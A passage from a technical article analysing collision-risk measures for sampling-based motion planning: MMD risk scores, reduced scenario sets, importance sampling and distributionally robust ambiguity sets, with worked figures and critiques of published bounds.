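|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| 20 cm | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.070 |
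| 2 m | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.044 |

If σ is much smaller than the collision depths, every collision is at nearly the maximum distance from zero, and the MMD is close to a rescaled collision probability. If σ is much larger, D is approximately √(2v/σ), so a collision four times as deep counts twice as much. A Gaussian kernel would make D proportional to v at small depths, which would give light scrapes less weight. In the doctoral thesis *Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy*, Sharma (2026) reports using a Gaussian kernel in the first paper of the series and the Laplace kernel since then.

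For a large bandwidth and depths that vary, the squared distance has a simple form:

MMD² ≈ (2/σ) · ∫ P(residual > t)² dt, over all t > 0.

When p is at most α, the CVaR of the residuals is the integral of P(residual > t) over t, divided by α. The MMD squares the probability before integrating, so it gives much less weight to rare, very deep collisions. In the 40 scenarios with collisions 0.10 m and 0.30 m deep, deepening the second collision to 1.30 m raises the CVaR by 250%, but raises the MMD by only 46% for σ = 2 m and 2% for σ = 0.2 m.

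There is no standard rule for choosing σ here. According to *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021), a common choice is the median of all pairwise distances between observations. When residuals are compared with a list of zeros, that median is zero whenever fewer than half of the scenarios collide, so computing the kernel would require dividing by zero. Sharma and Singh instead choose the σ that helps a small subset of trajectories represent the full set. That criterion doesn't account for how heavily a deep collision should count, and the resulting σ can change each time the vehicle replans. In their experiments, the constraint value is 1 minus a squared distance scaled by the size of an ellipse around the vehicles. The residuals therefore lie between 0 and 1 and have no unit, so σ can't be expressed in centimetres.

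### What squaring does

Sharma and Singh define MMD as the squared distance, so the quantity they minimise is p²D². For a single obstacle, squaring doesn't change which of two plans has the lower risk score, but it changes how the planner weighs risk against other objectives. With D fixed, lowering the collision probability from 5% to 4% reduces the squared score nine times as much as lowering it from 1% to zero. When p is already close to zero, reducing it further barely lowers the score, so the planner may accept a small risk for a slightly smoother ride.

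Squaring can also change the ranking of plans when there are several obstacles, because Sharma and Singh compute a score for each obstacle and add the scores. A plan with a 1% risk of hitting each of ten obstacles scores 10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 times D². A plan with a 10% risk of hitting a single obstacle scores 0.01 times D², ten times as much, although the total collision probability is about 10% for both. Adding unsquared distances would give the two plans the same score. A planner can avoid this problem by using the worst violation against any obstacle as the residual, provided it samples the obstacles' movements together.

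The sampled squared distance is too high on average. If all collisions have the same depth, it is a constant times the squared violation fraction, which averages p² + p(1 − p)/N for collision probability p and N scenarios. With 100 scenarios, the estimate is on average 19% too high for p = 5% and 99% too high for p = 1%. This bias is at least cautious, whereas the sampled CVaR is biased towards making plans look safer than they are.

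### How much the error bound guarantees

Sharma and Singh present the finite-sample guarantee as a key advantage of their measure. For kernel values between 0 and 1, the theorem in *MMD-OPT* states that, with probability greater than 1 − exp(−ε²N/4),

|sampled MMD² − true MMD²| ≤ 2(2/√N + ε).

They describe it as a direct application of a result by Gretton and colleagues. For two samples of N points, that result states that with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ε²N/4),

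|sampled MMD − true MMD| ≤ 4/√N + ε.

The original theorem, which Sharma and Singh cite, bounds the distance itself, but the theorem in *MMD-OPT* bounds its square and keeps the leading term 4/√N. The version for squares doesn't follow from the original, because the difference between two squares equals the difference between the distances times their sum, which can be as large as 2√2. Sharma's thesis repeats the version for squares for any two distributions. That version is true for a point mass, because the sharper bound below, even when multiplied by 2√2, is no larger than the bound claimed for squares.

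Neither version is much use to an engineer at the sample sizes the method is meant for. Two distributions are at most √2 apart under this kernel, so a bound of √2 or more is uninformative, and the leading term 4/√N alone is that large when N ≤ 8. With ε set for 95% confidence, the bound by Gretton and colleagues needs at least 31 scenarios to be informative, but some experiments in *MMD-OPT* use five.

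The bound is loose partly because Gretton and colleagues compare two noisy samples, and here one sample consists of zeros and has no noise. A direct argument then gives a smaller margin:

1. By the triangle inequality, the sampled and the true MMD differ by at most the distance between the sampled and the true mean embedding of the residuals.
2. The average of that squared distance is (1 − E[k(R, R′)])/N for two independent residuals R and R′. This is at most 1/N, so the average distance is at most 1/√N.
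3. Replacing one scenario moves the sampled embedding by at most √2/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from sums to other functions of independent variables, then limits the excess over the average to √(ln(1/δ)/N), with confidence 1 − δ.

The result is

|sampled MMD − true MMD| ≤ (1 + √ln(1/δ)) / √N.

Gretton and colleagues remark that bounds for a single embedding follow in the same way as their own, but they don't work them out.

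The table compares these bounds at 95% confidence. The last column gives the number of collision-free scenarios needed to certify a collision probability of at most 5%. Its figures for the three kernel bounds are for the most favourable case, in which all collisions are equally deep and much deeper than σ, so the MMD is p√2.

| Bound | Bounded quantity | Its largest value | Margin with 100 scenarios | Scenarios for a 5% limit |
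|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MMD-OPT* | MMD² | 2 | 1.09 | about 4.8 million |
| Gretton and colleagues | MMD | 1.41 | 0.78 | about 12,300 |
| Known point mass | MMD | 1.41 | 0.27 | about 1,500 |
| Hoeffding | violation fraction | 1 | 0.12 | 600 |
| Exact binomial, no collisions | violation fraction | 1 | 0.03 | 59 |

Gretton and colleagues call their bounds rather conservative, since the bounds must hold for every distribution. Sharma lists stronger theoretical guarantees as future work. But no proof can lower the last column below 59, the exact binomial figure, because a sample with no violations has an MMD of zero for any kernel.

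The kernel distance has no advantage in typical error, just as it has none in guaranteed error. For large N, the sampled MMD behaves like an average over scenarios of a score that is zero for every safe scenario. The relative standard error of this average is at least that of the violation fraction, √((1 − p)/(pN)). The two are equal only if all collisions receive the same score, because differences in depth can only add to the noise from the number of collisions.

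Both papers by Sharma and Singh also suggest that a normal distribution with variance 10⁻⁵ can replace the point mass. This is unnecessary because the similarity to zero has an exact formula, which *MMD-OPT* gives in its appendix. It is also harmful under a Laplace kernel, which is sensitive to tiny differences. With a bandwidth of 0.2, a plan that never collides would be about 0.09 from this distribution, the same distance as between a true point mass and a plan with a 6% chance of deep collisions.

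### Zero on the same event

The violation fraction, the sampled CVaR of the residuals and the sampled MMD with equal weights are all zero exactly when no sampled scenario collides, whatever the values of α and σ. The CVaR averages the largest residuals, and no residual is negative, so the CVaR is zero only if every residual is zero. The MMD is the violation fraction times D, which is positive whenever a scenario collides. This doesn't apply to the CVaR that Lew and colleagues use, because clearances can offset shallow collisions in that version.

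A planner that drives any of the three risk measures to zero therefore requires the plan to avoid collision in every sampled scenario. The scenario approach imposes the same requirement and provides the same evidence of safety.

When collisions are rare, all three estimates are usually zero. For a plan that collides with a probability of 1%, they are all zero in 95% of draws of five scenarios and 78% of draws of 25. Every residual in those draws is the same number, so there are no differences for the kernel to measure. Gretton and colleagues make a similar, more general point with a different construction. They draw m² points from one distribution and define a second distribution as uniform over those points. A sample of m points from the second distribution then has a better than 60% chance of containing no repeats, in which case no test can tell it from a sample of the first.

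In the experiments of *MMD-OPT*, every method's final plan has a risk score of zero. Differences in safety between those plans must therefore come from something other than this score, such as which scenarios each method checks or which of the many zero-risk plans the search happens to find. The risk measures do differ during the search, when some scenarios still collide. The MMD falls as a collision becomes shallower, at least if only one scenario collides, and so gives the optimiser a direction in which to move, whereas a violation fraction stays constant until the collision disappears.

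The equivalence also requires nonnegative weights. When Sharma and Singh replace the full sample with a weighted subset, they require only that the weights add up to 1. If two scenarios in the subset have the same positive residual and weights of 0.2 and −0.2, their contributions cancel, and the MMD can be zero even though the plan collides in both.

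## Choosing which scenarios to check

Drawing a scenario takes one run of the predictor or simulator. Checking it means measuring, for every candidate plan, how close the vehicle comes to the obstacle at each time step. In a search over 1,000 plans, each additional scenario therefore requires one draw and 1,000 checks. If checks are slow, for example because each one uses a three-dimensional map, it can be worth drawing many scenarios and checking only a few.

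Sharma and Singh build their planner on this assumption. It draws 100 predicted trajectories per obstacle but checks plans against a *reduced set* of N′ of them, sometimes as few as five. In an example from Sharma's thesis, a neighbouring car moves to the right lane in 91% of the sampled trajectories and to the left lane in 9%. Ten random picks would miss the left-lane manoeuvre 39% of the time. The reduced set contained both manoeuvres, with 90% of its trajectories moving right and 10% moving left.

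### How the planner selects the subset

The search uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random proposals and then shifts the next round of draws towards the best of them.

1. Each proposal gives every one of the 100 trajectories a random score and keeps the N′ trajectories with the largest absolute scores. It also contains a random kernel bandwidth σ.
2. For each proposal, the planner finds the weights β that add up to 1 and bring the weighted subset as close as possible to the full set, measured by the squared MMD between the two sets of trajectories.
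3. The planner ranks the proposals by the MMD that remains, fits a normal distribution to the scores and bandwidths of the best ones, and draws the next round from it.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best subset with its weights and bandwidth.

Step 2 has a closed-form solution for the weights, β = K⁻¹(c + ν**1**). K contains the kernel values among the kept trajectories, c contains each kept trajectory's average similarity to all 100, **1** is a column of ones, and ν is chosen so that the weights add up to 1. A graphics processor can therefore evaluate many proposals in parallel.

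Selecting five trajectories for one obstacle took 5 ms, and selecting 50 for each of three obstacles took 23 ms. The search for a plan took 10 ms with either 5 or 50 scenarios, so the smaller set did not make it measurably faster. Each check in this test was only a short formula for the distance between ellipses, and a planner with checks this quick could probably use all 100 scenarios.

The search over σ is flawed because a lower MMD can mean a better subset or merely a less sensitive kernel. As Simon-Gabriel, Ścibior and colleagues (2016) explain in *Consistent Kernel Mean Estimation for Functions of Random Variables*, all distributions start to look the same when the bandwidth σ grows. With a very large σ, even a single trajectory has an MMD near zero from the full set, so the engineer should at least put an upper limit on σ.

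Step 2 can produce negative weights. Suppose we describe each trajectory by its sideways offsets after one and two seconds, and the kernel's similarity halves with each metre of difference. If the full sample lies at (0, 0) and a subset contains only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the best weights are 0.6, 0.6 and −0.2. A plan that collides only in the third scenario would then have a weighted collision probability of −20%. A good search would avoid such a poor subset, but it can still choose subsets with a milder form of the problem. Requiring nonnegative weights removes the problem, but makes the calculation slower and the fit slightly worse.

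### What the supporting theorem promises

The planner chooses which scenarios to check by comparing trajectories, although the risk depends on residuals. Comparing residuals would require checking every plan against all 100 scenarios, which the method is meant to avoid. Comparing trajectories also lets the planner use the same subset for every plan.

A theorem by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues justifies this shortcut. If the weighted embedding of the scenarios converges to the true embedding as the number of points grows, then the embedding of any continuous function of the scenarios, such as the residual, converges too. The theorem also requires that scenarios stay within a bounded region, that the scenario kernel gives every distribution a different embedding, and that the sum of the absolute weights stays below a fixed limit. *MMD-OPT* omits the last condition when it restates the theorem,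 and its procedure doesn't enforce it.

The theorem describes a limit, and its proof gives no speed of convergence. Its premise also fails when N′ is fixed at five, because five points can't approach a continuous distribution however many scenarios the planner draws first. The theorem therefore gives no error bound for a subset of five. Sharma and Singh take it to mean that a small distance between trajectory sets implies a small distance between residuals, but how small the residual distance is depends on the plan.

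Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove a convergence rate for one family of kernels, the Matérn kernels, and for differentiable functions. The residual has a kink where contact begins, so it isn't differentiable. Even where the rate applies, it includes an unspecified constant and can get slower as the number of dimensions rises. A trajectory has two dimensions for every time step.

The theorem doesn't cover the violation fraction, which jumps when a scenario changes from a near miss to a light contact. If the subset includes one scenario 1 mm short of contact with weight −1 and another 1 mm past it with weight 1, the two almost cancel in the embedding but add 100 percentage points to the weighted violation fraction. A weighted CVaR, however, is correct in the limit, because the proof shows that the weighted average of any continuous function converges, including the average in the minimisation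 formula for CVaR. This contradicts Sharma and Singh's argument that reduced sets have a mathematical basis only for MMD.

The idea predates the theorem. *Computing Functions of Random Variables via Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space Representations* (2015) justified reduced sets by replacing the weighted points with an artificial sample in which each point appears a number of times proportional to its weight. This argument requires nonnegative weights, because a point cannot appear a negative number of times.

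### The test on 500 scenarios

Sharma and Singh drew 500 obstacle trajectories and compared their selected subsets with many random subsets of the same size. They measured three errors.

| Error measured | Selected subset compared with random subsets |
|---|---|
| Distance between the full and reduced sets of trajectories | Close to the best random subset |
| Distance between the full and reduced sets of residuals | Slightly worse than the best random subset |
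| Error in the MMD risk score | About the same as the average random subset |

The advantage disappears in the risk score, which is all the planner uses. Selecting the subset still protects against an unlucky random draw. In Sharma's plot, the worst random subsets give squared scores that are off by roughly 0.0035, which is the whole score of a plan with a 4% probability of deep collisions. Sharma and Singh also report lower collision rates with selected subsets than with random ones, which may reflect this protection.

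The test measures the distance from a subset to the 500 sampled trajectories, so it leaves out the sampling error of those 500. Estimates from the subset are affected by both that sampling error and the error from summarising the 500 with fewer trajectories.

### A representative subset can miss the danger

The selection ignores the plan, so it keeps typical scenarios rather than dangerous ones. In the running example, suppose it reduces 100 encroachments to the five at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles. The smallest gap that avoids all five is about 0.64 m, which leaves a true risk of 10%.

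Five random scenarios do worse on average than five representative ones, with a risk of 17%, and the standard deviation of the risk is 14 percentage points instead of 3. But the random five more often lead to a gap whose risk is within the 5% limit, in 23% of draws compared with only about 3% for the representative five.

Checking all 100 scenarios gives an average risk of 1%, and so does checking only the support scenario, the one with the largest encroachment. De Groot and colleagues use this kind of reduction when they drop boundaries that lie behind others, which does not change the result. The reduction requires a geometry that lets the planner identify, without a full check, which scenarios constrain the plan.

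The search can also easily leave out rare manoeuvres. If 2% of the trajectories turn across the car's path, omitting them adds only about 2 × 0.02², or 0.0008, to the squared MMD. With five scenarios to choose, the search can usually reduce the MMD more by matching the common manoeuvres better. If it omits the turns, a plan that collides only with the turning car would have a risk score of zero, although the full set of 100 has an 87% chance of containing at least one such turn.

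### Combining noise samples

When the vehicle's own motion is random, the scenarios depend on the plan, so the planner has to select a new subset for every candidate plan. Sharma and Singh's planner for this case draws N sequences of acceleration errors and N sequences of steering errors, simulates all N² combinations and selects N of them for collision checks. Selection raised its computing time per cycle from 0.10 s to 0.18 s.

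The N² simulated runs are not independent, because each error sequence appears in N of them. The variance of the violation fraction over all of them is

(A + S)/N + I/N²,

where A, S and I are the parts of p(1 − p) that come from the acceleration errors alone, the steering errors alone and their interaction. If only steering errors cause collisions, the 100 runs built from ten sequences of each kind contain just ten independent pieces of evidence. If none of the runs collides, the 95% upper limit on the collision probability is 26%, instead of the 3.0% that 100 independent runs would support. The same caution applies to the 10,000 pairs of robot and obstacle positions that Gupta and colleagues used.

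Combining the samples still helps when both sources matter. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues estimated the distributions of products, quotients and powers of two random numbers. Using all N² pairs of samples was the most accurate method, and using N separate pairs was the least accurate. A third method kept a random 1% of each variable's samples, optimised their weights and combined them. Its accuracy was in between, but closer to that of using all pairs. This test used smooth functions of two variables, which are much easier to summarise than a collision check on a whole trajectory.

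### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* also gets more information out of each check, but it draws the scenarios differently. The planner draws from a *proposal distribution* Q in which collisions are common, and corrects for this by weighting each scenario by w = P/Q, the ratio of its probability density under the original distribution P to its density under Q. The estimate of the collision probability is the sum of the weights of the colliding scenarios divided by N:

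p̂ = (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · (1 if scenario i collides, otherwise 0).

On average the estimate equals p, provided that Q gives some probability to every scenario that can collide. Its variance is

p(w̄ − p)/N,

where w̄ is the average weight of the collisions, averaged as they occur under P. For plain counting every weight is 1, which gives the familiar p(1 − p)/N. The ideal proposal would draw only colliding scenarios, in their original proportions. Every weight would then equal p and the variance would be zero, but constructing this proposal requires knowing p.

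Suppose the car leaves a gap of 1.5 m, which is three standard deviations, so the collision probability is 0.135%. A sample of 100 ordinary scenarios usually contains no collision, and the relative standard error is 272%. If the planner instead draws 100 encroachments from a normal distribution centred on 1.5 m, with the same standard deviation of 0.5 m, half of them collide on average. An encroachment of e metres has the weight exp(4.5 − 6e), which is 0.011 at 1.5 m and 0.0006 at 2 m. The average weight w̄ is 0.0059, and the relative standard error falls to 18%. Plain counting would need about 22,000 scenarios for the same precision.

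Schmerling (2016), in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*, applied the method to a simulated airplane following a planned path past obstacles. The algorithm first finds the most likely ways to collide, such as a wing strike at a particular time step. For each one, it builds a version of the noise that pushes the plane towards that collision. It then samples from a mixture of nine of these versions and the original noise, and adjusts their shares as results come in. This helps because many of the collisions are nearly the same event, such as wing strikes at successive time steps.

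The true collision probability was about 0.4%. With 1,000 samples, the average standard error over 30 trials was 0.209 percentage points for plain counting, 0.048 with fixed shares and 0.043 with adjusted shares. Adjusted shares therefore need about 24 times fewer samples than plain counting for the same accuracy. Preparing the proposal took 0.28 s, and a usable estimate took about 2 s on one processor core. This is fast enough to certify a finished plan for a 13-second flight but too slow to compare hundreds of candidates, because each would need its own proposal.

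### How a poor proposal fails

Janson and colleagues warn that there is no general method for choosing the proposal Q. Suppose the uncertain quantity is the car's own sideways drift, again with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. With an obstacle 1.5 m away on each side, the collision probability doubles to 0.27%. If Q is still centred on the right-hand obstacle, a collision on the left occurs about once in a billion draws and has a weight of more than 700,000. In practice the planner never draws one, so its estimate is 0.135%, half the true risk, with a standard error that looks as small as before.

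The estimate is still correct on average, because a one-in-a-billion draw would raise it enormously. Its true variance is over a million times that of plain counting, but the planner estimates the variance from the same samples, so its variance estimate misses this. Schmerling's fixed-share version had a milder form of this problem. In one run it twice sampled a collision with a very large weight, a sign that the proposal represented that kind of collision poorly.

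A common safeguard is to take part of the draws from the original distribution, as Schmerling does with a share of at least 10%. No weight can then exceed 10, and the variance is at most about ten times that of plain counting. With a 10% share, however, a left-hand collision still appears only once in about 7,400 draws, so a sample of 100 will almost always miss an obstacle that was forgotten when the sampling distribution was chosen.

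Janson and colleagues combine importance sampling with *control variates*, which correct the estimate using a related quantity whose average is known. If the estimate and this quantity have correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 19% of its original value.

Importance sampling also requires the ratio P/Q, which a predictor that returns only trajectories doesn't supply. If the predictor works by transforming normally distributed random numbers, the planner can change the distribution of those numbers instead, but it must then find which numbers lead to collisions.

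### Which estimates and bounds each method supports

| Method | Estimates it can serve | Do bounds for independent samples apply to a fixed plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | Violation fraction, CVaR, MMD | Yes |
| Reduced set | MMD and weighted CVaR, both only in the limit | No |
| All N² noise combinations | Violation fraction, CVaR, MMD | No, but they apply to N separate pairs |
| Importance sampling, fixed proposal | Collision probability, CVaR, MMD | Those for averages, if the weights have a known limit; not the exact binomial bound |
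| Importance sampling, adjusted proposal | Collision probability, CVaR, MMD | Not directly, because later draws depend on earlier ones |

Even if no scenario in a reduced set collides, the risk can exceed the upper limit calculated as if all 100 original scenarios had been collision-free. That limit is 3.0%, but the gap of 0.64 m in the earlier example causes no collisions in the subset and has a risk of 10%. The limit for five independent scenarios, 45%, holds in that example, but no theorem guarantees it for selected scenarios, because the search examined all 100 before choosing. The engineer can still get a guarantee by testing the final plan on validation scenarios.

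With a fixed proposal, the draws are independent, but each collision counts as its weight instead of 1, so the total no longer follows a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality still applies, with the largest possible collision weight as the range. At the 1.5 m gap with one obstacle, that weight is 0.011, which shrinks the margin for 100 scenarios at 95% confidence from 12.2 percentage points to 0.14. A typical estimate of 0.135% then gives an upper limit of about 0.27%. Plain counting would need about 1,100 collision-free scenarios to reach the same limit.

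This guarantee requires knowing the largest weight, and therefore every way to collide. With the second obstacle, the weights have no upper limit. The 10% safeguard limits them to 10, which still makes the margin too wide to be useful. Schmerling's confidence intervals don't require the largest weight. They extend one estimated standard error on each side of the estimate, so they are approximate and can miss a kind of collision that the samples don't contain. If the algorithm adjusts the proposal during sampling, the engineer can restore independence by freezing the proposal after a trial run and estimating the risk from new draws.

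## Guarding against a wrong scenario distribution

An engineer can guard against both sampling error and model error by requiring the collision probability to stay within α for every distribution near the sampled one. These distributions form an *ambiguity set*, and the requirement is a *distributionally robust* chance constraint:

P(collision) ≤ α for every distribution within distance ε of the sampled one.

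If the true distribution lies in the ambiguity set, the plan satisfies the limit under that distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can serve as the distance that defines the set. Here it compares distributions of the scenarios themselves, such as the obstacle's encroachments, so the distance doesn't depend on the plan. Sharma and Singh use MMD only to score a plan's residuals and leave ambiguity sets to future research.

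### A chance constraint over an MMD ball

Nemmour, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distributionally Robust Nonlinear Chance-Constrained Optimization with Finite-Sample Guarantee*, take all distributions whose MMD from the sample is at most ε. They bound the worst of them with a smooth function h(ξ) = g₀ + g(ξ) of the scenario ξ, where g₀ is a constant and g belongs to the kernel's space. The function must be at least 1 in every scenario where the plan collides and at least 0 in all others, so the collision probability under any distribution is at most the average of h. The averages of g under two distributions differ by at most their MMD times the norm ‖g‖, which is the length of g in the kernel's space. Every distribution in the ball therefore satisfies

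P(collision) ≤ g₀ + (1/N) · Σ g(ξᵢ) + ε‖g‖.

By a duality theorem, the smallest value of the right-hand side over all such functions equals the worst-case probability, so the bound loses nothing.

The norm grows when g changes steeply. The collision indicator has no finite norm under the usual kernels because it jumps from 0 to 1. So h has to start rising before contact, which means it also penalizes near misses. At a gap of 1.5 m, for example, h could be zero for encroachments between −1.5 m and 1.1 m and climb to 1 at 1.5 m. It also rises below −1.5 m, where there are hardly any scenarios. With a Laplace kernel and a bandwidth of 1 m, h has a norm of about 1.8 and an average of about 0.6%, so the bound is 0.6% plus 1.8 times the radius.

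### The radius that covers the true distribution

The radius comes from the same argument that bounded the error of the sampled MMD score. The sampled mean embedding lies on average at most 1/√N from the true one, and McDiarmid's inequality adds a margin for the confidence. For a kernel bounded by 1, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ if

ε = 1/√N + √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

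For N = 100 and δ = 5%, the radius is 0.10 + 0.245, or about 0.35. If the kernel is never negative, as with the Gaussian and Laplace kernels, two arrows are at most √2 apart instead of 2, and the radius falls to 0.27. The radius doesn't depend on the number of coordinates in a scenario, so it is the same for a single encroachment and a whole trajectory.

### What the ball costs and what it buys

Suppose we move a share q of the sampled probability to one scenario in which the plan collides. The MMD between the old and the new distribution is q times the distance between the sample and that scenario. This distance is at most √2 for a nonnegative kernel, so the ball contains such a distribution for q = ε/√2. With ε = 0.35, the worst-case collision probability is therefore at least 24% for any plan that could collide in some scenario, even if it collides in none of the 100 sampled scenarios.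 Without the constant g₀, the margin is larger because the function g must reach 1 by itself. This takes a norm of at least 1, so the margin on top of the violation fraction is at least 0.35. By comparison, Hoeffding's margin for one fixed plan is 0.12.

Widening the gap doesn't remove this floor, because the kernel treats all very distant scenarios as about equally different. With 100 scenarios, no gap meets a 5% limit unless the engineer can rule out encroachments beyond it. The floor falls to 5% at about 2,400 scenarios, and the example function for the 1.5 m gap needs about 19,000 to meet the same limit.

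In return, the bound holds for every plan at once. Whether the ball contains the true distribution does not depend on the plan, so the planner can search over any number of plans using the same scenarios without weakening the guarantee. The Rademacher bound also holds for every plan at once, but it needs about 33,000 scenarios for a single disc-shaped obstacle.

Nemmour and colleagues also propose bootstrapping to get a smaller radius. Their procedure repeatedly draws N scenarios from the sample with replacement, computes the MMD between each resample and the original, and takes the 95th percentile as the radius. For 100 draws from a normal distribution it returned 0.013, and a comparison with 10,000 fresh draws gave 0.010. The published algorithm omits the square root, so the correct radius is √0.013, or 0.11. Entering 0.013 into the constraint makes the ball nine times too small. Even the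 correct value leaves a floor of 8%, and its 95% confidence is only approximate at finite N.

### The version a solver can handle

No solver can check that h lies above the indicator in every possible scenario, so Nemmour and colleagues replace the indicator with the CVaR expression and check the condition only at the N sampled scenarios. This gives up much of the protection against a wrong distribution. If a plan avoids a collision in all sampled scenarios, the zero function passes the check, and because its norm is zero, the constraint holds however large the radius ε is.

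Their finite-sample guarantee allows for this with an extra term, M√(2 ln(1/δ)/N), where M is the width of the range of constraint values. This term should also be divided by α, but the printed result omits the division. With the correction, and with constraint values between −2 m and 2 m, the guarantee for N = 100 and α = 5% is only that the CVaR is below 20 m. The proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to a fixed plan, although the authors remark that a version for all plans is possible.

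In a test with three investments, portfolios were chosen on samples of different sizes and each was evaluated on a million new draws. On average over 16 runs, portfolios chosen with the ordinary sampled CVaR constraint violated the true constraint at every sample size, while those chosen with either MMD version met it from 100 samples upwards. The bootstrap radius allowed higher returns than the one from the formula.

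### Wasserstein balls

The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. It is measured in the units of the scenario, here metres. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) compute the worst case over a Wasserstein ball exactly and without an optimiser. They move the sampled scenarios into collision, nearest first, until the average distance moved reaches the ball's radius.

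Suppose none of 100 scenarios collides, the closest five miss by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cm, and the Wasserstein radius is 1 cm. Each scenario carries 1% of the probability, so moving the closest one into contact uses 0.1 cm of the radius. Moving the first four uses all of it, so the worst-case collision probability is 4%. If the car leaves another 10 cm, the same radius moves only 3.2 scenarios, and the worst case falls to 3.2%. With the MMD ball, a wider gap does not help in this way. When no sampled scenario collides, limiting the worst-case collision probability to α is equivalent to a sampled CVaR constraint with an added margin of ε/α, where ε is the radius.

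Dividing by α turns even a small radius into a large added margin. Gracia and colleagues set the radius to an upper bound on the average distance between the sampled and true distributions, plus φ√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), where φ is the largest possible distance between two scenarios. If encroachments never exceed 2 m in either direction, φ is 4 m. For 100 scenarios and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.49 m and the first is at least 0.06 m. At α = 5%, the added margin is then 11 m, which is useless because a 2 m gap is already safe. With 100,000 scenarios, the radius is about 1.8 cm and the required gap is about 1.4 m.

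These figures are for a scenario with one coordinate. For d > 2 coordinates, the average Wasserstein distance shrinks like N^(−1/d). According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), halving the radius takes 2^d times as many scenarios, and no better rate is possible in general. An obstacle trajectory of 20 positions in the plane has 40 coordinates, so halving the radius would take about a trillion times as many scenarios, compared with four times as many for MMD, whatever the number of coordinates.

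*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) proves that the rate of convergence depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, so the empirical distribution converges faster when trajectories vary in only a few ways. A ball that contains the true distribution is sufficient for a valid upper limit on the risk, but a smaller ball can also give one for a particular family of constraints. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) develops radii for such smaller balls. Gracia and colleagues avoid high dimensions by learning a separate ball for each quantity that matters, such as the robot's position in the plane.

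### Sets defined by mean and covariance

A third kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and covariance. Summers's *Distributionally Robust Sampling-Based Motion Planning Under Uncertainty* uses this set in a planner that grows a tree of possible paths. To guard against the worst case at a straight boundary, the plan must stay √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations away. At α = 5%, this is about 4.36 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution.

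For α = 5% the factor is 4.36, and the gap grows from 0.82 m to 2.18 m. The distribution that requires this gap puts 5% of the probability at 2.18 m and the rest at −0.11 m. Under the normal distribution, the risk at that gap would be about one in 150,000. More data doesn't shrink the set of distributions, even if the engineer knows the mean and covariance exactly. If they are estimated from a small sample, the set may not contain the true distribution.

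In Summers's experiment, with α = 10%, the paths stayed farther from obstacles than paths planned without the constraint, and one corner behind narrow gaps appeared too risky to reach. He reports no collision rates.

### What the motion-planning experiments found

Gracia and colleagues compared their Wasserstein planner with Summers's method and with a later variant that divides the permitted risk among obstacles more cleverly. The robot had to cross a two-dimensional space with a collision risk of at most 1% per time step. (The paper prints this as a required safety probability of 0.01.) The Wasserstein planner used 100 million sampled trajectories and a confidence level of 99.9%. The table gives the share of 100 runs in which each planner found an acceptable path within 300 seconds. The Wasserstein planner's results are for the variant that chooses adaptively between a fast and an exact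 check.

| Environment | Noise | Summers | Variant with risk allocation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | normal | 13% | 25% | 81% |
| Passage of width 0.5 | normal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.3 | normal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.18 | normal | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Random obstacles | not normal | 3% | 9% | 76% |
| Passage of width 0.5 | not normal | 0% | 0% | 100% |
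| Passage of width 0.3 | not normal | 0% | 0% | 33% |

In simulation, the resulting plans succeeded in 99–100% of trials. This is a large advantage over the moment-based planners, but it depends on 100 million samples, more than any planner could draw while driving. Gracia and colleagues learn the balls once, before planning, which works because their robot has linear dynamics and its random error doesn't depend on the chosen path. They also cluster the samples into a smaller set and add the Wasserstein distance between the original and clustered sets to the radius. This preserves the guarantee, whereas the reduced sets chosen by MMD have no error bound.

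For nonlinear robots, *Learn-To-Propagate* (Figueiredo, Jungers and colleagues, 2026) uses far coarser distributions of only two or four points. It divides the space into as many cells, counts the samples in each cell and computes exact binomial limits on its probability. The ball's radius is the largest Wasserstein distance compatible with those limits. At every step of the motion, the radius can grow by a factor as large as the sensitivity of the dynamics. This factor was 1.21 for a simulated tractor with a trailer, which would multiply the radius by about 28 million over 90 steps. The planner therefore stops at intermediate points, simulates fresh samples up to each point and learns a new, small ball from them.

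The method solved all five test problems in every run, and none of the 5,000 simulations per problem was unsafe at any time step. For a fixed plan, that supports an upper limit of 0.06% on the probability of being unsafe at each time step, at 95% confidence. Without relearning, the method solved none of the five problems. A planner that checked 1,000 simulated particles solved one problem in every run, two in 80–85% of runs and two in none. On the tractor, it reached its two-minute time limit in every run.

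In both papers, the stated confidence covers all time steps together, but the collision limit applies to each step separately, so it doesn't bound the risk of the whole path.

Many planners don't compute a covering radius. Gracia and colleagues observe that earlier sampling-based planners with Wasserstein sets tuned the radius instead. With as few as six samples, the tuned robust controller in *Risk-Aware Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Vessels in Natural Waterways* (2023) had no collisions in 100 simulated scenarios. Controllers based on the plain sample average and on a chance constraint collided at every sample size, and more often with fewer samples. The robust controller's radius of 0.0015 was assumed to give the best balance of cost and safety. The result shows that a well-chosen margin helps, but it provides no guarantee at N = 6 for a new waterway, where the best radius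 may be different.

### Covering the predictor's error

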